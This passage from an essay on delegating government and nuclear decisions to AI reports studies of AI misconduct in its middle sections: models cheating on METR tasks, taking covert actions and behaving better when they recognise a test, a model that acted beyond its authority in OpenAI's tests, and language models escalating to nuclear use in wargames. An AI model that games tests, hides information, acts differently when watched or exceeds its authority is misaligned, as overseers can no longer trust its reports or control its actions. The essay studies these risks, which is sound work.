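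Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen.

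In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a full strategic attack or went further. King's College London, where Payne works, used a milder headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*. Signalling covers alerts and displays of force, but Payne reports the same 95% for actual use.

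| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic attack or went further | Games in which its action became all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column comes from only three events. Gemini chose all-out war once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had just described its nuclear strikes as "controlled". No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

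In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it almost too peaceful.

The game encouraged some of this behaviour, so these results may be weaker evidence against delegation than they appear. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and won outright if it gained enough. Civilian survival was not part of the conditions for winning. A model that plays ruthlessly under such rules may only be playing well. Wiener had a very similar worry about a machine that learns war from games and wins on points. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and says that nobody proposes giving language models control of nuclear weapons.

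Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models and hardly any about how people would behave in a crisis. They find it unsurprising that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. This is a good objection to using the games to study human wars, but it matters less for delegation, where the question is how the model would behave. Their explanation would even add to the worry about delegation, since a model in command of real missiles would have been trained on the same books.

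No one has yet shown that AI behaviour in war games predicts how AI would act in a real crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set AI players against each other as nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute, and conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It might come from the training texts, the wording of the instructions or the rules of the game. In some games a language model also decides what happens after each move, as GPT-3.5 did in the 2024 simulations. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what actually happens in the game.

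In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had language models and national-security experts play the same wargame, about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. This is the right kind of experiment because it puts people and models in the same situation, but like all the others, it was only a simulation. The experts also knew the crisis wasn't real, so their choices aren't a reliable standard for judging the models.

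### Tests that no longer measure what they should

Newer models may well handle these crises better. But it has become harder to find out how competent a new model is, even at ordinary tasks that have right answers.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's competence by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which ranges from seconds to many hours. In June 2026 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

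Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks the answers. How to score it depends on the purpose of the test. Someone measuring what a model can do has a reason not to count cheating as an ordinary failure, since a model that finds a loophole may also have been able to do the task properly. For someone deciding whether to delegate, cheating is worse than failing, because a government can plan for an official who sometimes says that a job is beyond him, but one who fakes the results will mislead it until something goes wrong.

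Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to its task. Extra training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it stated that they were in a test and more if it stated that they weren't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

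Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, and more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that wrong number. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way until 2015, because their software detected the test and cleaned up the exhaust. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could find it in the code, but a language model can learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it.

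This undermines estimates of reliability based on clean records, which assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. That assumption worked well enough for landing systems, since an autopilot cannot tell a test flight from a scheduled one. People do behave better when watched, but employers have long experience of how much better, and can ask a person's former colleagues.

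Tests can still expose faults. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests in which the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do. For delegation, whether a system stays within its authorised scope may be the most important thing to test, because a government that hands over one decision needs to know that the system will not take others.

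The company learned something definite from that failure and would have learned much less from a pass. Matlin likewise argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot show that it is safe to use in a real conflict. He thinks no wargame that uses language models should influence military plans or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

### Where people provide a yardstick

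A benefits office can still find out whether a program makes fewer mistakes than its clerks. It could randomly assign 10,000 claims to each and have experienced reviewers check the decisions without knowing whether a clerk or the program made them. If the clerks got 4% wrong and the program 3%, a difference that large would arise by chance much less than once in a thousand trials. The office only has to show that the program makes fewer mistakes than people who make many, so it doesn't need billions of hours of evidence. The Australian government could have learned from such a trial, within months, that income averaging produced false debts.

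Such a trial works because the decision repeats and someone can establish the right answer afterwards. Medical diagnosis often meets both conditions. Bail meets them partly, and researchers could work out some of the missing answers because strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The case for delegating these decisions is strong, at least on competence, and a government that refuses to look at the comparison is probably harming people.

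National economic decisions are harder to evaluate than bail decisions, where researchers can compare stricter and more lenient judges. The American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, and economists still argue about whether a rescue would have prevented the worst of the crisis. No other government faced the same choice in the same circumstances. Economists can compare countries that chose differently, but those countries differ in many other ways too. Economists therefore could not prove that a program recommending a rescue was right, or that the officials who decided against one were.

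Moor proposed examining the reasons behind decisions that have no clear right answer. Language models can give reasons at any length, and often write them better than a minister would, but it is unclear how far those reasons explain what a model does. Payne made each model write an assessment before it chose, and notes that GPT-5.2 sometimes described its worsening position accurately and then did nothing about it. People's stated reasons don't always explain their actions either, but judges and voters have much more practice allowing for this in people than in machines.

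For nuclear war, we have little evidence of how well even humans decide. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, 81 years ago. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for software, an observer with no other knowledge would give only an even chance of another 81 years without nuclear use. Payne adds that this record may reflect survivorship bias. Every crisis so far has ended without nuclear use, so nobody knows how much pressure leaders can take before they use these weapons.

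This is too little evidence to justify trusting presidents, as supporters of delegation can fairly point out, but it gives no reason to trust a program more. Nobody has a count of human mistakes to compare with a program's. The human record also comes from leaders who had real weapons and expected to die if they got it wrong, whereas a program's record would come from simulations, and the program might detect that they were simulations.

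## Does keeping a person in charge solve the problem?

More than once during the Cold War, computers gave false warnings of a nuclear attack, and people decided not to believe them. Supporters of automation can therefore propose a compromise: the machine does most of the work, and a person can always overrule it. According to Premise 4 of the argument against delegation, such supervision doesn't make up for missing evidence about the machine. Whether that is true depends heavily on how much time the supervisor has and what else she can check.

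### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. It was a simulation used for testing, but ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly.

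In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how people had caught the mistake. Within a minute, officers at other command posts saw that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. In less than six minutes, a conference of officers concluded that the alarm was false. A later National Security Archive posting begins with a different claim, that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two accounts seem incompatible, and Brown had a reason to reassure the president.

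In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused two more alarms. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same form as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. On 3 June the screens of the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, many more. Its bomber crews started their engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives three reasons why officers stopped believing the screens within minutes. No satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

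On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) describes how he reasoned that a real American attack would involve a huge number of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. He reported that the warning was false, and he was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

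Kania thinks a more trusting officer could have caused a nuclear war. This may overstate the danger, because Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors could have waited for the ground radars. Also, most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

A program could have made the comparisons that people made in 1979 and 1980, and it could have included Petrov's rule about small attacks if a programmer had thought of it. But people could apply this knowledge without anyone foreseeing that they would need it.

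### Why it might go differently in a crisis

Borning (1987) concluded in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. People had time to notice the errors, and NORAD's procedures required a second, independent system to confirm an attack. The staff also had plenty of practice with odd signals. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. But nobody had ever called the highest level of conference, which brings in the president.

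Borning expected officers to be much less willing to blame the computer during a crisis. He describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. One general feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which at the time called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

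Even in calm times, people sometimes followed procedures after they had reason to stop. On 3 June 1980 an airborne command post took off in the Pacific after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault, and the Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft again because the duty officer had instructions to do so at any sign of attack. Hart and Goldwater call the precaution prudent, and it was easy to reverse. But GAO, which audits the American government, told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

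The person in charge may also have very little time. The White House aide William Odom said another false alarm, about a submarine missile off Oregon, made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Brian Cantwell Smith points out that a decision within seconds is unsafe for people too, and this applies almost as well to a decision within minutes.

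Newer technology could also remove the kind of evidence that helped people in 1980, when officers caught a fault because two sources disagreed. Borning noted that the armed forces wanted computers to merge data from many sensors into one picture, because people could no longer do it fast enough. A merged picture might have hidden the disagreement.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is often harder than doing its job. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. They then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which are usually the hardest, and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

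Both jobs go badly for predictable reasons. Studies of attention had found that even a motivated person can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense. The better the machine, the less practice its supervisors get, so she concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training people.

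The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how this can happen. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected without reliable airspeed readings. The flight computers also stopped protecting against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

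The aircraft was still flying normally. The crew needed only to hold the nose angle and engine power at suitable settings until the airspeed readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

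French investigators found that the two copilots had never trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed readings there. The captain was resting when the trouble started. He came back about a minute and a half later and had to work out what was happening while the aircraft fell. The stall warning made this harder because, after sounding continuously for almost a minute, it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

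Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude and landed safely, so people can manage this kind of takeover. But an airline that counts on its pilots as the backup has to keep them in practice, and Air France had not done so for this emergency.

### Automation bias

A supervisor may also have enough time and skill but accept the machine's answer anyway. This is automation bias, which leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

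In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right about when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

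Experts also sometimes follow wrong advice from machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed mammograms to 27 radiologists, along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

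For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. Some of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

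In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These figures also count trials with good advice. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. But the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

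The study's findings about officers are encouraging, but training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got only 52%, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but this may not fully correct the problem. The two surveys were also three years apart, and no one in either feared for their life. The design could not test whether people miss a problem that the machine fails to report.

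People can also cause a disaster by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kania says the ship's Aegis system mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted it too much. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation fits the second account better, because the ship's recordings showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, while crew members reported a fighter descending towards them.

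### Approval and blame

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others require officials to have discretion or "meaningful" involvement. All of them assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed experiments and found that people mostly can't, and that they often override the algorithm when it is right.

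He concluded that these policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a program that nobody should use and reassure the public that an official reviews its output, even though that safeguard doesn't work. Michigan's investigators, for example, let through many of the computer's false findings of fraud.

But the findings the computer made alone were wrong even more often, so a weak check may be better than none. Removing people from Robodebt also made its harm worse. Green can accept this, because he objects that requiring review makes the program easier to adopt. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed supervision works, and get public approval before they start. This seems right for benefits and policing, where an agency can test its reviewers on cases with known answers, but such evidence would be very hard to produce for a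 missile warning.

The reviewer may also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest person absorbs the responsibility, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France 447, where much of the public criticism fell on the pilots.

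In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gives the example of someone supervising a self-driving car on a boring road. She can't realistically keep paying attention, but she is still responsible if the car crashes. Uber's safety driver was held responsible in this way after the company's fatal self-driving crash in Arizona. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

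Fear of blame also affects whether supervisors override a machine. Ito points out that it is "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." An official who approves a bad recommendation can say she followed the system, but if she rejects a good one, she can cite only her own judgment. Unless her employer protects her, she has a reason to approve nearly everything.

### When supervision works

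The same supervisor can improve one system and damage another. Suppose a machine gets a fraction e of its decisions wrong. The supervisor corrects a fraction c of those mistakes, but also overturns a fraction f of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, so review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

A supervisor who catches 60% of a machine's mistakes and overturns 1% of its correct decisions would lower a 10% error rate to 4.9%. If the machine were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same supervisor would raise the error rate to about 1%.

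*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. If a supervisor can stop a missile launch but cannot order one, her veto may be worth having even if she uses it wrongly much more often than rightly, because it matters more that she uses it when the warning is false.

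One way to make supervisors more effective is to make them think before they see the computer's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had some people make their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation, though they liked the system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which also found that the best designs get people to check the output independently, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

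Incentives matter too. In a follow-up to their flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students they would have to justify their performance. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. These students could see the gauges and had time to read them, so holding them accountable was different from blaming someone after a crash for failing at an impossible task.

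Supervisors also need practice at finding mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite another review that found people make more automation errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People searching images also miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports therefore insert pictures of weapons into screeners' X-ray images and tell the screeners afterwards whether they missed one. A benefits office could do the same with false claims and wrong refusals.

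Breast cancer screening can meet these conditions. In Sweden, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported a trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each X-ray, as usual. For the other half, an AI system first estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the X-rays and two read those with the highest risk. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The radiologists had time to look at the images themselves, they read images every day, and later tests could show whether they were right.

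The Strategic Air Command also improved its supervision after June 1980. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously could not see. It also changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. These were good repairs, but they could not give anyone more time in a real missile attack.

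### What the rules require

Several governments now promise to keep people in control of important decisions. Some of these promises are much more specific than others.

| Rule | What it covers | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | High-risk civilian uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits | Systems that a person can understand, disregard and stop | Binding, from December 2027 for most listed uses |
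| Statement by the American and Chinese presidents, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Political promise |
| American defence act for 2025, section 1638 | American nuclear weapons | AI must not weaken the principle that people act to carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Human control and oversight | Not binding |

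Article 14 matches the research most closely. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. The article mentions automation bias by name. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires supervisors to have suitable training and authority. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of mistakes that supervisors must catch, so Green's objection still applies. The Act also excludes military systems.

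These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The nuclear rules are shorter. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together, but their statement includes no way to check that either side complies. The American law, which Biden signed the next month, is a statement of policy about the country's own weapons. The UN resolution calls on nuclear-armed countries to keep people in control of command systems that use AI, and to publish policies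 saying so. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it.

The joint statement and the American law are mostly about who makes or carries out the decision, but the errors in 1979, 1980 and 1983 were in the information that people received. In a 2022 policy document, the United States went further and promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. This is a better standard, but a person can help produce a warning without being able to tell that it is wrong.

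A country could also satisfy a requirement for human control without giving people much of a choice. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack had killed its leaders. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. For example, if the system had lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. The officers would have had to decide with little information and no one to consult.

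*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes a fictional war in which leaders approve every attack. After two ships collide in the South China Sea, an American AI system recommends a show of force to deter China. A Chinese system interprets the American preparations as the start of an attack and recommends striking first. Leaders on both sides approve their systems' recommendations, and less than two hours after the collision, a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions of people. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence that this would happen, but no one in it breaks a rule about human control, and Borning worried in 1987 about real alerts setting each other off in the same way.

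### Leveson's case for simple systems

Nancy Leveson, who helped investigate the Therac-25 accidents, would first simplify the machine that people have to supervise. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that nuclear command systems have avoided catastrophe mostly because their engineers were conservative. Designers of nuclear bombs relied on simple mechanical devices, not software, to prevent accidental explosions. She wants designers to remove unnecessary features, use as little software as possible, and leave out AI, because she sees no way to establish enough trust in AI now or in the foreseeable future.

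Her main reason is that complicated systems can fail when every part works as its designers intended. In one case, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the aircraft fired a live missile instead. The pilot was in charge and followed his instructions exactly, but nobody seems to have known that the software could do this.

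She gives another example from an analysis of American missile defence, with the details changed to keep the real system secret. The launch station could receive permission to fire only while the system was tracking at least one active target. Operators could choose the rules for when a target stopped being active. If they switched off all the rules, old targets would stay active forever. An operator who then entered the firing command by mistake would immediately enable a launch, even with nothing in the sky. Leveson thinks designers make most "operator error" inevitable and then blame the operator.

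Simplicity has drawbacks, and Leveson admits that nuclear command systems can no longer avoid software in critical functions. Hart and Goldwater also pointed out that nobody could collect and analyse warning data in time without computers. Leveson's total exclusion of AI is harder to defend for advisory uses. A program that only looked for reasons to doubt an alarm might have helped in 1980, provided that officers could still see the raw sensor data and did not treat a failure to find such reasons as confirmation. Her argument is much stronger for the launch itself, where an extra feature adds ways to start a war by mistake.

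Governments could also simplify the decision the person has to make. Borning contrasts launch on warning with a policy of waiting until there is proof that an attack has taken place. Military planners have worried about waiting because the country may lose its land-based missiles. But missiles on submarines at sea would survive, so the country could still retaliate. Its leaders would not have to decide within minutes whether to believe a warning, and if it were false, they would find out when no warheads landed.

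## Would a reliable machine be entitled to decide?

Suppose a government had excellent evidence that a program could manage the economy or an epidemic better than any minister. Many people would still object to letting it decide, because they don't think a machine can have legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. Philosophers disagree about what this right requires, and in the 1980s a computer manager in California asked the American courts to rule on a version of the question.

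### Choosing the goal

Moor thinks we could one day let a competent computer make most kinds of decision, but should never let it choose our basic goals and values or set the priorities among them. His examples of basic values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. We judge other decisions by these values, and by definition we have no further values by which to judge them. If a computer replaced human welfare with computer welfare as the goal, everything it did afterwards might look right by the new standard. Moor thinks computers could still make many decisions within this limit, since people rarely change their basic values.

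Deborah Johnson replies that nobody can keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. Suppose, for example, that a government tells a program to minimise deaths during an epidemic, and the program compares two policies. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Deaths from the disease this year | Deaths over the next ten years from postponed medical care |
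|---|---|---|
| Close schools and postpone operations | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Keep everything open | 3,000 | 200 |

If the program counts only this year's deaths, closing is better by 1,000 lives. If it also counts later deaths, staying open is better by 300. People chose the goal, as Moor requires, but "minimise deaths" leaves open which deaths to count. If the government didn't choose a period, the program set one, or a programmer did because the program needed a value.

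The instruction also gives weight only to deaths. A program that followed it exactly would keep families away from dying relatives for months if that prevented one more death. A health minister would presumably want to add other goals, such as children's schooling, but then somebody has to decide how many deaths to accept to save a term of school. A vote might not settle this, because people's individual rankings may not combine into a consistent group ranking.

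Moor could answer that people should make these choices as well. The government could set the period and the weights, and the program could pause and refer the matter to officials whenever its answer depended on something nobody had decided. But it can flag only the assumptions that it or its makers have identified, and a large program contains many that no official will read. If it referred all of them, it would again be mostly advising rather than deciding.

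Deborah Johnson seems to be right that there is no clear line around values, but Moor's limit is still useful. Officials could run the program with several time periods and sets of weights and see where its recommendation changes. In the example, they would learn that the recommendation depends on whether they look beyond the first year, and they could make that choice themselves. But society-wide decisions often depend on such choices, so Moor's limit excludes much more than he expected.

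The essay from the Institute for Ethics in AI instead draws the line between original decisions, which lay down rules, and derivative ones, which apply them. It argues that computers should make only derivative decisions. Suppose a nurse follows hospital guidelines and gives low priority to a young woman with chest pain, who then has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse. The essay argues that every computer decision should trace back in this way to a person who is willing to answer for it. This works well when somebody wrote the guidelines, but less well when a program learned from old cases which patients to put first, because perhaps nobody chose the rule it uses.

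*What machines shouldn’t do* goes further and argues that machines should not make evaluations at all. One reason it gives is that machines that make evaluations could change our values. This could happen without anyone intending it. If a program ranked hospital patients by urgency for twenty years, doctors might come to define "urgent" by its ranking.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher is concerned with how people take part in decisions. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within that system. He doesn't mean that computers seize power, and he thinks such systems can have many good qualities. Officials can also keep their jobs in an algocracy. But if a tax office's program picks people to investigate for reasons too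 complex for anyone to follow, the official who signs the letters has no basis for disagreeing with its choices.

Danaher separates two complaints about such systems. One is that they collect and use people's data secretly. The other, which he thought had received less attention, is that people can't understand how the systems reach their results. A taxpayer might see every record the office holds on her and still not know why the program chose her.

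Danaher explains why this matters by comparing theories of legitimacy. Some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results. He objects that they might have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. Others judge a procedure only by whether it treats people with respect and lets them take part, but that view could justify a procedure that predictably does harm. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both a procedure's results and how it treats people.

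He then adapts an argument by the political philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make decisions legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get those results, it seems that those people should have most of the power. Estlund saw this as a threat to democracy, and Danaher points out that the same reasoning works for algorithms. The better they become, the stronger the case for using them, even if citizens can no longer follow or influence what the government does. He thinks it would be morally undesirable to resist, presumably because people would lose the better decisions. He also thinks it would be hard to find a satisfactory way to keep people involved, so he ends rather pessimistically.

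People accept some decisions that nobody can explain, so lack of understanding can't be the whole problem. English juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, and voters don't have to give reasons for their votes. These decisions are probably acceptable because ordinary people make them. Opacity does more harm when it prevents people from objecting. If a program stops a man's benefit and nobody can tell him what information it used, he can't show that it made a mistake.

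### Why people accept central banks and judges

Nine people at the Bank of England set the interest rate, which affects nearly everyone with a mortgage, a job or savings. Voters did not elect them, and few citizens could check their economic models. People defer to judges and medical regulators in much the same way. Someone who supports letting computers decide can fairly ask what these people have that a program would lack.

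| Safeguard | Bank of England's rate-setters | Senior English judges | A program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Ministers choose most of them under an Act of Parliament | An independent commission runs the selection | Parliament could authorise it by law |
| Reasons | They publish minutes and their individual votes | They explain their rulings | It could write reasons, which might not explain what it did |
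| Appeal | None against the rate itself | Usually to a higher court | Officials or a second program could hear appeals |
| Dismissal | They serve fixed terms | Both Houses of Parliament can ask for a judge's removal | The government could switch it off if it had a substitute |

Most of these safeguards could also apply to a program, appointment most easily. Even Diella, Albania's virtual minister, is the legal responsibility of a prime minister whom voters can remove. Nobody can appeal against the interest rate now, so it would be odd to insist on a right of appeal if a program set it.

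Dismissal is harder to copy because it removes bad decision-makers and also gives those in office a reason to be careful. A governor, for example, may expect hostile questions from Parliament and want to keep her reputation. Nobody knows whether the prospect of being switched off would make a program careful, and it could instead give a capable one a reason to hide its mistakes. The governor also has to live in the economy she affects, although this is a limited safeguard because rich officials often escape the results of their decisions.

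The Bank's authority is also narrow. The government sets its inflation target, currently 2%, and the Treasury has a legal power, never used, to take over interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. If a program had an equally narrow task, and the government could overrule it in practice as well as in law, it would be hard to explain why the Bank is legitimate and the program isn't. Someone who thinks only people may govern people would still object, but would have to explain why having a person decide matters so much for setting interest rates. The objection is more persuasive against a program with power over taxes, health and policing together, a combination no central bank has.

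### Deferring without abdicating

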